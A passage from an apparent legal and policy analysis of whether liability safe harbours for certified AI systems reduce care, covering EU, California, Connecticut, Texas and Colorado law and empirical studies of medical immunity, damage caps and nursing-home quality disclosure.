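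*Rationalizing Internet Safe Harbors* (Lemley, 2007) describes a patchwork of protections for online services that vary with the type of claim. For copyright claims, a 1998 statute lets a website that hosts users' uploads avoid paying damages for infringement if it meets several conditions. It must remove material promptly after a valid complaint. It must also act if it knows that particular material infringes, or knows of facts that make the infringement obvious.

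The statute doesn't require a host to monitor its site, so a host can wait for complaints. If it pays people to watch uploads, it will discover some pirated films, and it must then remove them or lose its protection for those films.

Courts limit this incentive through the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said the defendant must believe that a fact is very likely to be true and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeal court held that wilful blindness can also defeat the copyright safe harbour, but only if it concerns specific infringing material. A general awareness that users often upload pirated clips is not enough.

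*In re Aimster* (2003) is especially relevant to certificates that hide private data. Aimster encrypted the files users exchanged on its file-sharing service, and argued that it therefore could not know which ones infringed copyright. The court held that a company could not gain immunity by using encryption to keep itself ignorant. By the same reasoning, a court might treat a company that adopted zero-knowledge proofs to avoid learning about unaffordable loans as knowing about them, though a company that used the proofs to protect applicants' privacy would have a much stronger defense.

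The doctrine of wilful blindness covers only deliberate avoidance. A bank is wilfully blind if a manager hears that its software often swaps digits and cancels an audit to avoid proof, but not if nobody at the bank ever thinks of an audit. Ordinary negligence law can cover the second case because liability depends on what the bank should have known. A safe harbour that protected the bank unless it had actual knowledge would therefore remove a reason to look for harms, even if courts applied wilful blindness strictly. Lawmakers could avoid this by withholding protection when the certificate holder "knew or should have known" of the harm.

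Large platforms have sometimes done more than the copyright statute requires. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, describes "DMCA-plus" agreements, under which platforms use automated systems to enforce copyright. These systems benefit both platforms and copyright owners, so a commercial relationship can give a company a reason to look for harm even when the law does not. Banks may have less of this incentive, because borrowers have much less bargaining power over a bank than film studios have over a video site.

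The other conditions of the safe harbour have not all worked as planned. The statute expected the industry to develop standard technical measures for protecting copyright, but a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) reports that none emerged in nearly 25 years. It also says courts have interpreted the duty to cut off repeat infringers loosely. If an AI safe harbour relied on future standards, those might not emerge either.

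A safe harbour is also worth little if its holder would not have been liable anyway. Cotropia and Gibson (2018), in *Convergence and Conflation in Online Copyright*, argue that court decisions have moved so close to the statute's terms that websites can ignore the statute and rely on those decisions. ICLE's *Decorative Safe Harbors* argues that more recent rulings, including one involving the internet provider Cox, have left some safe harbours with little to protect against by narrowing companies' liability for what their users do. A loan certificate would likewise be worth little where borrowers had no right to sue.

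### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take relevant safety requirements into account, so compliance can help a manufacturer. A compliant product can still be defective, because people may be entitled to expect more safety than the requirements provide. The manufacturer has a complete defence based on compliance only if following a legal requirement caused the defect. A developer that was free to add another safeguard would find this hard to prove.

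Non-compliance has a stronger effect than compliance. If the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of damage that occurred, the court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer must then rebut the presumption. American courts take a similar approach but often treat a breach as conclusive.

Under the directive, records of individual decisions could matter more than proof of compliance. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A detailed log could help a manufacturer rebut these presumptions, but a certificate showing only that the system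 passed a check would help much less.

The directive also covers some harms that appear after certification. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot do so if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A certificate issued at release would therefore be a poor defence against a fault the manufacturer later failed to repair.

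The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A borrower could not use it to claim for an unaffordable loan. The family of a pedestrian killed by a certified self-driving vehicle could use it to sue the developer of defective software, but would generally need to rely on national law to sue the fleet operator for ignoring the faults.

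## What AI laws now attach to a certificate

At the end of 2026, certifying an AI system would give a company little protection from lawsuits by injured people in California, Connecticut, Texas, Colorado or the European Union. California's legislature took the immunity provision out of SB 813 before passing it. Connecticut will let juries hear about an outside check, but only for the harms that the check examined. Colorado's new law rules out compliance as a defence to other claims.

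### How California's bill lost its shield

The March 2025 version of SB 813 created an affirmative defence for certified systems, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee read it as allowing the developer, any company that deployed the system and its end users to rely on the same certificate.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. The revised text, which CalMatters reproduces, applied only to claims against developers. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had "exercised reasonable care" unless the claimant presented admissible evidence that the court found contrary to that presumption.

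Under this change, the fleet company in the committee's example, which ignores faults in certified self-driving software, would have had no protection. The software's developer would have kept the presumption, but the pedestrian's family could have rebutted it by showing, for example, that the developer had received reports of the faults and done nothing. The revised text also set no demanding standard of proof for rebutting it. Someone suing for negligence has to bring evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have changed few verdicts.

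A later version dropped the presumption. By July 2026, the bill would have had a state commission write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed that minimum (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). These two levels resembled the tiered certificates that Papakonstantinou and colleagues proposed to stop a minimum standard from becoming a maximum. The final act has no such tiers.

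Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with a bill that CIO Dive reports creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Under the enacted text, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Companies can choose whether to use one. The act's audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they are closer to a review of procedures than a test of a model's safety.

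No liability protection remains in the act, which contains neither a defence nor a presumption. It provides only that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Falling short of a standard does not by itself create liability.

This clause covers both developers and deployers. It will probably make it harder for a California judge to keep an audit from the jury entirely, as New Jersey courts generally do with FDA clearances. But it refers to whether an audit took place, not how well the company did, so a claimant could also use an audit that found weaknesses.

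The clause doesn't require the audit to have covered the harm in dispute. Suppose an audit examined how a bank controls its interest rates, and a borrower sues over an unaffordable loan. A judge could tell the jury that the audit deserves little weight, but the clause doesn't require the judge to do so.

In the earlier example, a $15 call to an employer saved the bank $45 in expected liability, so the bank would stop calling only if its shield exceeded two-thirds. An audit is unlikely to sway that many juries. But in the model with two kinds of care, a shield of 15 to 18 per cent was enough to cancel the certificate's benefit, and an audit would provide that if it led juries to reject one in six valid claims over harms it never examined.

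### Connecticut's limit on scope

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot that avoids this problem. From July 2027 to June 2030, the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five verification organisations. Each must specify the risks it will check AI models for, the level of risk it considers acceptable, and how it will measure whether verified models stay within that level once in use. This resembles Hadfield's idea of judging private regulators by outcomes, except that each organisation proposes its own targets.

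In a lawsuit over an injury or property damage, the verification is admissible only to the extent that the claim concerns a specific harm within the scope the state approved. Suppose an organisation verified driving software against collisions with pedestrians. The developer could tell the jury about the verification if sued over such a collision, but not if sued by a passenger who broke a wrist because the car braked too hard. The verification therefore gives developers no protection against claims over uncertified harms. Even for certified harms, the act doesn't specify how much weight a jury should give the evidence.

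Verification cannot be used as a defence in enforcement actions by the attorney general or a state agency, because the act makes it inadmissible there. An earlier draft offered AI users who followed approved guidelines some protection under the state's data privacy and unfair trade practices laws, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly. In the final act, the section that contained this programme instead covers an inventory of state agencies' AI systems.

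A company loses the benefit of verification if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important, or failed to make a correction the verifier required. Knowing of a danger isn't listed, but a company that knew of a serious danger and carried on would probably count as reckless. The exceptions apply to a person "whose artificial intelligence model has been verified", which describes a developer better than a fleet company using someone else's software. A court might have to decide whether a fleet company that ignored faults could still tell the jury about the verification.

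The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. The suggested criteria include whether the pilot met its targets for preventing harm, how much the industry took part, and its effect on innovation. None of them concerns harms outside the approved scope, although the University of Connecticut institute that develops the criteria could add one that does. Without it, the state might conclude that verification succeeded even if companies were neglecting those harms.

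### Texas rewards companies that look

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, and the attorney general enforces it. A lawyer interviewed for IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* pointed to its "intent element", which means carelessness alone does not violate the act. The act's defences apply only to violations of the act, so they would not help a company against an ordinary negligence claim.

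Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes the bill's main defence. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through feedback, testing or following state guidelines. The defence also covers a violation that the company finds in its own risk review, but only if it "substantially complies" with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. A certificate could help prove such compliance, but the company must still have found the violation.

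This defence gives companies a reason to look for problems, whereas critics thought SB 813 gave them a reason not to. It resembles the disclosure rule discussed earlier, but as the law firm summarises it, the company does not have to repair the harm. A separate provision gives companies a chance to cure violations if they document the cure and change their policies. A company that found a violation and did nothing would also risk supplying the evidence of intent that the attorney general needs.

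The RISE Act, a bill that U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from lawsuits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish descriptions of their models and the models' limitations, and update them within 30 days of discovering an important new way for a model to fail. A developer that hid a known danger would therefore lose its protection.

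### Colorado gives no defence

Colorado's 2024 AI act gave deployers that followed its rules a presumption of reasonable care in cases brought by the attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced that act in May 2026, and under it compliance "is not a defense" to breaking any other law. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

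The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about lending, jobs, housing and several other subjects. Suppose a bank using such a tool refuses an applicant because someone typed an income of $2,400 instead of $4,200. The bank must explain the tool's role within 30 days. If the applicant asks, the bank must also explain how to correct the figure and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. A valid certificate could not replace this review. The reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence, which could include a payslip, and must not simply default to the system's output.

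These rights exist only after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or much worse terms. In the original example, the mistake was approving a loan the borrower could not afford. That borrower would have no right to an explanation or a review under the new law, and could sue only under laws that already existed.

If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix it, but can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Under the law, a vendor also generally cannot promise to pay damages for a customer's own discriminatory use of its system, so it could not sell a certificate with that promise attached. The customer can still buy insurance.

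### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. These requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. European standards bodies are writing *harmonised standards* that turn them into technical specifications. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system that meets the standard also complies with the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them.

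The presumption belongs to the system's provider, which is usually its developer. It concerns conformity with the AI Act and does not protect anyone from a claim for compensation. For credit assessment, the provider checks the system and signs the declaration of conformity itself, without an outside certifier. A bank that builds its own lending model would be both provider and deployer.

The act also provides for harms that its requirements do not cover. If a compliant system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, regulators can order the provider to address that risk, which could mean changing the system or withdrawing it.

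Deployers have a separate duty to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. This requirement comes close to covering the swapped digits, but relevant and representative data can still contain a wrong figure. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use, which is the opposite of what the fleet company in the California example did.

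Banks have their own small safe harbour, because they fulfil the duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Whether a bank that follows those rules would notice unaffordable loans depends on how well the rules deal with AI.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for credit assessment, employment and other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the start date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready.

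The regulation also made it easier to look for some harms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the regulation extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A bank whose certificates show that its model was not given applicants' race still needs some data on race to check whether the model treats groups differently.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who can benefit | Which claims and harms | Legal effect | If the holder knows of a danger |
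|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, March 2025 draft | Anyone using or supplying a certified system | Injury and property damage | Complete defence | Defence continues unless the misconduct is intentional |
| California, amended 2025 draft | Developers | Injury and property damage | Presumption of reasonable care | Claimant can use that knowledge to rebut the presumption |
| California, enacted SB 813 | Developers and deployers | Any lawsuit over harm from AI | Audit is relevant evidence | Court can weigh that knowledge against the audit |
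| Connecticut pilot, from July 2027 | Mainly developers | Private claims over injury or property damage within the verified scope | Verification is admissible | Benefit ends if the company was reckless or failed to make a required correction |
| Texas, in force | Developers and deployers | State action for violations of the AI act | Complete defence for violations the company discovers itself | Discovery can earn the defence |
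| Colorado, from January 2027 | Nobody | None | Compliance is no defence to other laws | State can skip the 60-day cure period if the violation was knowing |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Providers | Regulators' checks under the AI Act | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard reaches | Deployer must report the risk and suspend use |

### A certificate for one decision

None of these laws gives special effect to a certificate for a single decision. California's audits examine controls, Connecticut's organisations will verify models, and the EU's presumption applies to systems. In all three places, the bank's loan certificate would be ordinary evidence.

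The certificate could still help the bank meet its record-keeping duties. Colorado requires deployers to keep records of their compliance for at least three years after a decision, and gives version identifiers as an example. The bank's certificate already identifies the model version. In the EU, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

In Colorado, a bank that uses a certificate that hides private data would still need to keep the underlying file. A person who was refused a loan can ask what types of personal data the bank used and where the data came from, and can have wrong data corrected.

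Courts could also use certificates to divide blame. In Colorado discrimination cases, courts split fault between developer and deployer, and a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended or provided for. If a bank's certificates showed that it had used a lending model for a purpose the developer never intended, the developer could use them in its defence.

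Connecticut's verification organisations will need procedures for reassessing a model after a material change. To rely on a verification in court, a company may therefore have to show that the verified version made the disputed decision. A certificate for that decision could prove that it did, or that a careless update had put a different version into service.

Such a record should not be hard to get into evidence. Since 2017, the US federal rules of evidence have let a qualified person vouch in writing for a record produced by an electronic process, so nobody has to testify in person that it is genuine. The court would still decide what the record proves. If the bank's certificate contained a fingerprint of the loan file, the borrower's lawyer could use it to show that the file listed an income of $4,200 when the bank approved the loan. A payslip for $2,400 would prove the mistake, and the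 certificate's list of four rules would show that none required the bank to check the income.

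## Whether protection from liability reduces care

American doctors order fewer tests and treatments for patients who cannot sue them. Most studies find that the patients do no worse, but one large study finds that avoidable injuries in hospitals rise by 10 to 15 per cent after a state limits what injured patients can win in court. There is much less evidence from other industries.

The medical studies test only part of the case against certificates, because a doctor who gains immunity, or whose state limits damages, does not have to pass any check in return. They can show what happens when liability falls, but not whether the check required for a certificate would offset any loss of care.

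### Patients who could not sue

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. During the period they covered, 2003 to 2013, service members could not sue over negligent care they received in a military hospital. Their spouses could sue over their own care there, and both could sue over care in a civilian hospital.

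Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides whether service members can sue, so comparing service members in each would have shown little about the effect of lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber estimated those other differences using family members and retirees, who could sue wherever they were treated. They also studied what happened when military hospitals closed, and list 15 closures in their appendix. A closure cut nearby patients' chances of being treated in any military hospital by 23 per cent. Service members who moved to civilian care gained the right to sue, while their families already had it.

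The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent and diagnostic testing by 22 per cent, with similar results from both methods. Immunity had no measurable effect on deaths or readmissions. Patients whose conditions could not wait also received less treatment, which makes it less likely that the result came from patients choosing where to be treated.

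The evidence on spending is stronger than the evidence on harm. Service members are young and healthy, and fewer than one patient in 200 in the study died within 90 days. About 154 in every 10,000 hospital stays involved a patient safety incident. A 10 to 15 per cent increase due to immunity would have added only 15 to 23 incidents per 10,000 stays, which would be hard to detect.

Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, so they may gain less from ordering extra tests. Many treated both patients who could sue and patients who could not, and some probably treated the two groups in much the same way out of habit. If so, the study understates how much care would change if nobody could sue.

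Differences between the hospitals could also distort the comparison. *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) found that military families had notably better results when they gave birth in civilian hospitals. The earlier study allows for such differences only if they affect service members and their families about equally.

### Limits on damages

Many states cap the damages a patient can win for pain and suffering. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied what happened to patients after Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. They compared hospitals there with hospitals in 26 states that did not adopt caps in those years.

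Law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an early version of the study for Jotwell in 2015. She reports that a broad range of avoidable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent in the states with new caps. Deaths did not rise noticeably. The injuries increased gradually, so a study of only the first year or two might have missed the change.

Hospitals also got worse at preventing harms that rarely lead to lawsuits. Relias Media quotes research by Black that found increases both in cases where surgeons left objects inside patients, which often lead to lawsuits, and in bloodstream infections from catheters, which usually don't. Cutting back on training and supervision may lead to more of both. This is the case in the earlier model where each of the two kinds of care makes the other easier to provide.

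The study identified injuries from billing records, which miss many of them, and something other than the caps may have changed in the five states at about the same time. Engstrom also finds it surprising that caps would have such a large effect. Only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, most doctors have insurance, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on that doctor's claims record. Perhaps hospital managers, who see the total cost of claims, respond more than individual doctors do.

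### Why the results differ

The military patients had no right to sue, while patients in the five states could still sue for smaller sums. If the amount of liability were all that mattered, the military study should have found more harm.

A likelier explanation is that the two studies measured different kinds of care. A doctor may order fewer scans for patients who can't sue, but a hospital can't easily limit measures such as infection control to patients who can. Families could still sue over treatment in a military hospital, so the hospital had a reason to keep up its infection control and surgical checks, which also protect service members. A cap on damages makes every patient's claim less expensive, so it weakens the hospital's reason to pay for such measures.

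If only a few of the bank's loans carried legal protection, the bank would still have a reason to maintain good income data for the rest, but if certificates protected every loan, it could save money by neglecting the data altogether. Although each certificate covers only one decision, certificates may therefore have the same effect as broad protection when the bank issues them for all its decisions.

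Zabinski and Black's result may also be unusual. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no evidence that care got worse after states adopted caps. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found that most studies showed no link between liability and the quality of care. But of 12 studies that used measures such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction, five found a link in at least some of their analyses.

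*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) is the most comprehensive review and covers more than 100 findings. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on damages reduce the use of many services, though not clearly diagnostic or obstetric ones, and that patients generally do no worse. But they list a study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the research, and hospitals have an interest in limiting lawsuits, although the review sets out the contrary findings in detail.

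A study that finds no effect may be too small to detect one. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) makes this point about rare injuries, which researchers may have to pool to detect a change. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review by Mello and colleagues, adds that doctors often misunderstand the law and do not respond to real differences in their risk of being sued. A doctor who has never heard of a cap on damages won't become less careful because of it. A bank's lawyers would certainly hear of a new safe harbour for certified loans, so banks might respond more than doctors do.

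Frakes and Jena also found some support for the defenders of certification. Care may have improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but it didn't get measurably worse when states changed the law in ways that arguably excused poorer care. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the gains came in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change where it was already good. Defenders expect this pattern when a clear standard reaches careless companies. But the doctors in the study could be sued for falling below the higher standard, so the result supports strong standards backed by liability, not an exemption from liability.

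### Wasted effort and useful care

Doctors practise *defensive medicine* when they order a test mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. If a patient does not need a scan, dropping it saves money and does no harm. Lower spending is therefore poor evidence that patients are getting less useful care.

The loan example has the same problem. In the earlier table of income checks, a $15 call prevented $45 of expected harm, while another $20 spent on bank statements prevented only $9 more. Suppose a new safe harbour leads one bank to stop reading statements but keep making the calls. It spends $20 less per application, and society is $11 better off. Another bank, which only ever made the calls, stops making them. It spends $15 less, but society is $30 worse off. A researcher who looked only at spending would think the first bank had become more careless than the second.

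In Frakes and Gruber's military study, spending fell without any measurable harm to patients, which suggests that protection from liability mainly reduced wasteful care. Zabinski and Black's study found more avoidable injuries, which suggests that useful care fell. Both could be right, because a hospital can order too many scans while spending too little on preventing infections. Lower liability would then reduce both the waste and the useful care.

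Findings are mixed on whether less liability leads to less treatment. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted 50 findings on how legal reforms affected procedures during childbirth, such as caesarean sections. Ten showed fewer procedures, ten showed more, and 30 showed no clear effect. One of the increases was in caesareans in the military system, where doctors had immunity. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits might be more willing to perform a risky operation, whether or not the patient needs it.

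Caps can also affect patients by changing the number of doctors. Courtemanche and Garuccio found good evidence that caps attract or retain doctors in some places. A patient might then receive slightly less careful treatment but get it sooner. Similarly, a safe harbour might lead lenders to make more loans, including some to people who could afford them but would otherwise have been refused.

### Guidelines as safe harbours

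Laws that protect doctors who follow clinical guidelines most closely resemble compliance certificates. A guideline sets out what to do in a particular situation, and the doctor gains protection by doing it for a particular patient.

In the 1990s, a Maine law gave doctors an affirmative defence if they followed one of 19 guidelines in anaesthesia, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, or radiology. One guideline covered when emergency doctors could safely skip neck X-rays after a car accident. More than 400 doctors joined, but in eight years none of them used the defence in court, and the state let the law expire.

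The guidelines probably applied to no more than 1 or 2 per cent of malpractice cases in the state. Defence lawyers also worried that jurors would dislike a doctor who seemed to treat patients from a checklist, so they preferred to present their clients as professionals who had considered each patient's needs. A bank might face a similar problem if its only defence against a ruined borrower's claim was a valid certificate.

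According to the medical website KevinMD (2014), researchers later reviewed Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and estimated how each would have ended under a broader law, with a safe harbour for doctors who followed guidelines. Only three claims decided against doctors would have been decided in their favour. Another 14 would probably have been decided against doctors because they had not followed a guideline.

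The researchers also found that following the guidelines would have prevented harm to the patient in 41 cases, or 63.1 per cent of the claims in which doctors had departed from them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*. The main benefit of a safe harbour could therefore be to persuade more doctors to follow good guidelines. But the researchers were estimating results from old files, so they could not observe whether a safe harbour would lead doctors to follow guidelines more often or to take less care over everything else.

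The results from Maine and Oregon suggest that a narrow safe harbour removes very little liability, because most lawsuits concern something its rules do not cover. This should reassure critics who fear that any legal protection will make companies careless. But it also gives companies that want certification mainly for legal protection a reason to ask for a defence that extends beyond the harms their certificates check, like the one in the March 2025 version of California's SB 813.

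In *Medical Malpractice*, a report for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, Mello and Kachalia (2016) described the evidence on newer reforms, including guideline safe harbours, as very limited. They thought these reforms deserved more testing in the United States.

### Devices and drugs

The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which protected makers of fully approved medical devices from most state claims, let researchers see how companies respond to immunity. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) found that after the decision, approvals of device types with a high risk of liability increased relative to types with a low risk. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which may mean they expected patients who could no longer sue the maker to sue them instead.

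A rise in approvals is not evidence that companies became careless. The FDA still had to approve each new device, and some may have saved lives. Galasso and Luo (2024) report in the Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that device makers introduce fewer new products when they face more lawsuits, which supports the argument that liability can discourage useful activity. To learn whether immunity reduced care, researchers would need to compare injuries or recalls among similar devices before and after the decision.

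The reaction of doctors suggests another effect that matters for AI. If a safe harbour protected only the developer of a lending model, injured borrowers would have more reason to sue the bank. The bank might then check the model's decisions more carefully, partly offsetting any decline in the developer's care. A safe harbour that covered both companies, as California's original bill would have done, would remove this effect.

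Michigan's former law on approved drugs gave manufacturers more protection than other states did, but it is a poor test of whether protection reduces care. Manufacturers sell the same drugs throughout the country, and Michigan has only about 3 per cent of the population, so protection there barely changes a manufacturer's total liability. It would be unlikely to make drugs noticeably more dangerous, even if national protection did. For the same reason, a single state's safe harbour might have little effect on a national AI developer but a large effect on a credit union that lends only in that state.

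### Data security

A 2018 Ohio safe-harbour law gives companies an affirmative defence against certain tort claims over data breaches if they maintain a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST. The programme must suit the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws. Connecticut and Texas protect companies only from punitive damages, and Texas limits this protection to smaller businesses.

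There is little evidence on whether these laws have changed spending on security or the number of breaches. Their effect would be difficult to measure, because a company that improves its security may discover breaches it would previously have missed, which could make its record look worse. Many companies also hold data on people in several states, and Ohio's defence does not block every kind of claim that customers could bring elsewhere.

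Unlike the bank's four rules, the recognised frameworks generally require a company to keep assessing new risks, so a company that follows one properly has to look for dangers that no rule names. A company could still do this as a formality. But the bank would be more likely to find swapped digits if its certificate required it to investigate a sample of its loans each month than if the certificate only required an interest rate below 12 per cent.

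Utah's law also deals with known dangers. A company loses its defence if it had actual notice of a threat to its data, failed to act within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. The fleet operator in the California example would have lost its protection under a similar rule. But like the copyright safe harbour, the rule gives companies little reason to look for threats.

### Companies that already face few lawsuits

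A safe harbour can reduce care only if the threat of lawsuits was increasing it. That threat may be weak, because borrowers may not know that a bank used AI, that their file contained an error, or that the error caused the bank to approve the loan. If only 2 per cent of harmed borrowers won compensation, which is the share of negligently injured patients who sue, the $15 call to an employer would save the bank 90 cents in expected liability instead of $45.

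Removing those 90 cents would rarely change the bank's decision. With or without a certificate, the bank would make the call if it also prevented $20 of bad debts, and would not if it prevented only $10. Complete immunity would change the decision only if the call's other savings were between $14.10 and $15.

Legal protection is most likely to reduce care when a deployer would otherwise face expensive lawsuits. When a self-driving vehicle kills a pedestrian, for example, the family knows who operated it and can claim a large sum. A group of loan applicants who suspect discrimination may be able to bring one lawsuit over thousands of decisions. Publicity and regulators may still give the company reasons to be careful in such cases.

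Doctors also have reasons to be careful that an automated lender may lack. A doctor who cannot be sued still meets the patient, belongs to a profession with strong ethical rules, and can lose a medical licence. If a bank approves loans automatically, its staff may never speak to the borrower. Studies that find liability protection has little effect on doctors' care may therefore underestimate its effect on a company's.

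Low exposure to liability today is also a weak reason to grant immunity, because courts may become more willing to hear claims over AI decisions and better records could make those claims easier to prove. A safe harbour that removes only 90 cents of liability now could remove much more in ten years.

A test of a safe harbour would need to run long enough for any decline in care to appear. Connecticut must evaluate its verification pilot within 18 months of the start, which may be too soon to detect a decline if companies reduce care as gradually as hospitals did in Zabinski and Black's study.

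## Whether effort moves from uncertified harms to certified ones

In 2002 the US government began publishing selected facts about the health of nursing-home residents. Homes improved some of the published figures but got worse at things the government didn't publish. But random safety inspections in California reduced workplace injuries overall. Neither check protected anyone from lawsuits, so these results can show what checking does by itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory allows for both results, because two tasks can compete for the same hours or make each other easier.

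### Nursing homes

The government's Nursing Home Quality Initiative covered six states from April 2002 and the whole country from November. Homes could not opt out, and researchers could compare homes in the six pilot states with homes elsewhere over the seven months before the national rollout.

Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that published scores improved and unpublished ones got worse, with no evidence that homes cut the resources they put into quality. The homes seem to have moved effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones. The figures below come from a companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, which covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Inspectors check roughly 190 points and issue a citation for each one where a home falls below the minimum standard.

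| Measure | Published? | Average | Change after publication began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with bladder and bowel problems | Yes | 4.6% | Down about 1 percentage point |
| Residents who need help with daily activities | Yes | 26.8% | No clear change |
| Citations for other aspects of care | No | 1.1 per inspection | No clear change |
| Citations for quality of life and administration | No | 4.5 per inspection | Up about 1 per inspection |

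Publication didn't improve every published figure. Lu points out that some are very hard to change, since even the best nursing cannot restore the independence of a resident who can no longer move.

Unpublished aspects of care held steady while quality of life got worse. Lu tentatively suggests that some unpublished care involves the same work as the published measures, which offsets the competition for nurses' time. For example, a nurse who helps a resident to the toilet may also notice a bruise, but can't organise the afternoon's activities at the same time.

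Stricter inspectors in the pilot states could also have produced more citations, but they would probably have issued more citations for care too. Lu found no significant change in residents' average health, so homes do not appear to have improved their scores by choosing healthier residents.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Lu's main estimate is that publication added 1.2 citations of all kinds per inspection. In the raw averages for for-profit homes, citations rose from 6.84 to 6.98 in the pilot states and fell from 7.23 to 6.96 elsewhere, so the two changes differ by only about 0.4. The 1.2 estimate depends on statistical adjustments for factors such as location, season and type of home.

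Nonprofit homes responded much as for-profit ones did, although they had fewer citations to begin with. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on unpublished measures. A charitable purpose therefore doesn't seem to prevent this kind of shift. Lu also warns against assuming the shift was harmful. If the published measures matter most to residents' health, concentrating on them may be a good use of limited staff.

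Other studies of the same policy had mixed results. *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* used small homes that did not have to report as a comparison group. Two of three published measures improved, but preventable returns to hospital within 30 days, which the government did not publish, did not significantly improve and sometimes became more common. *Does Information Matter?* used the early start in the pilot states, as Lu did, but found the initiative was generally unrelated to the quality of care, although homes that faced more competition improved more than others.

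More direct evidence that effort shifts comes from factories in China. Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers and found that a bonus for producing more lowered the quality of their work. But a bonus on every item is probably a much stronger incentive than a certificate that a company either has or doesn't have.

### Designing for the test

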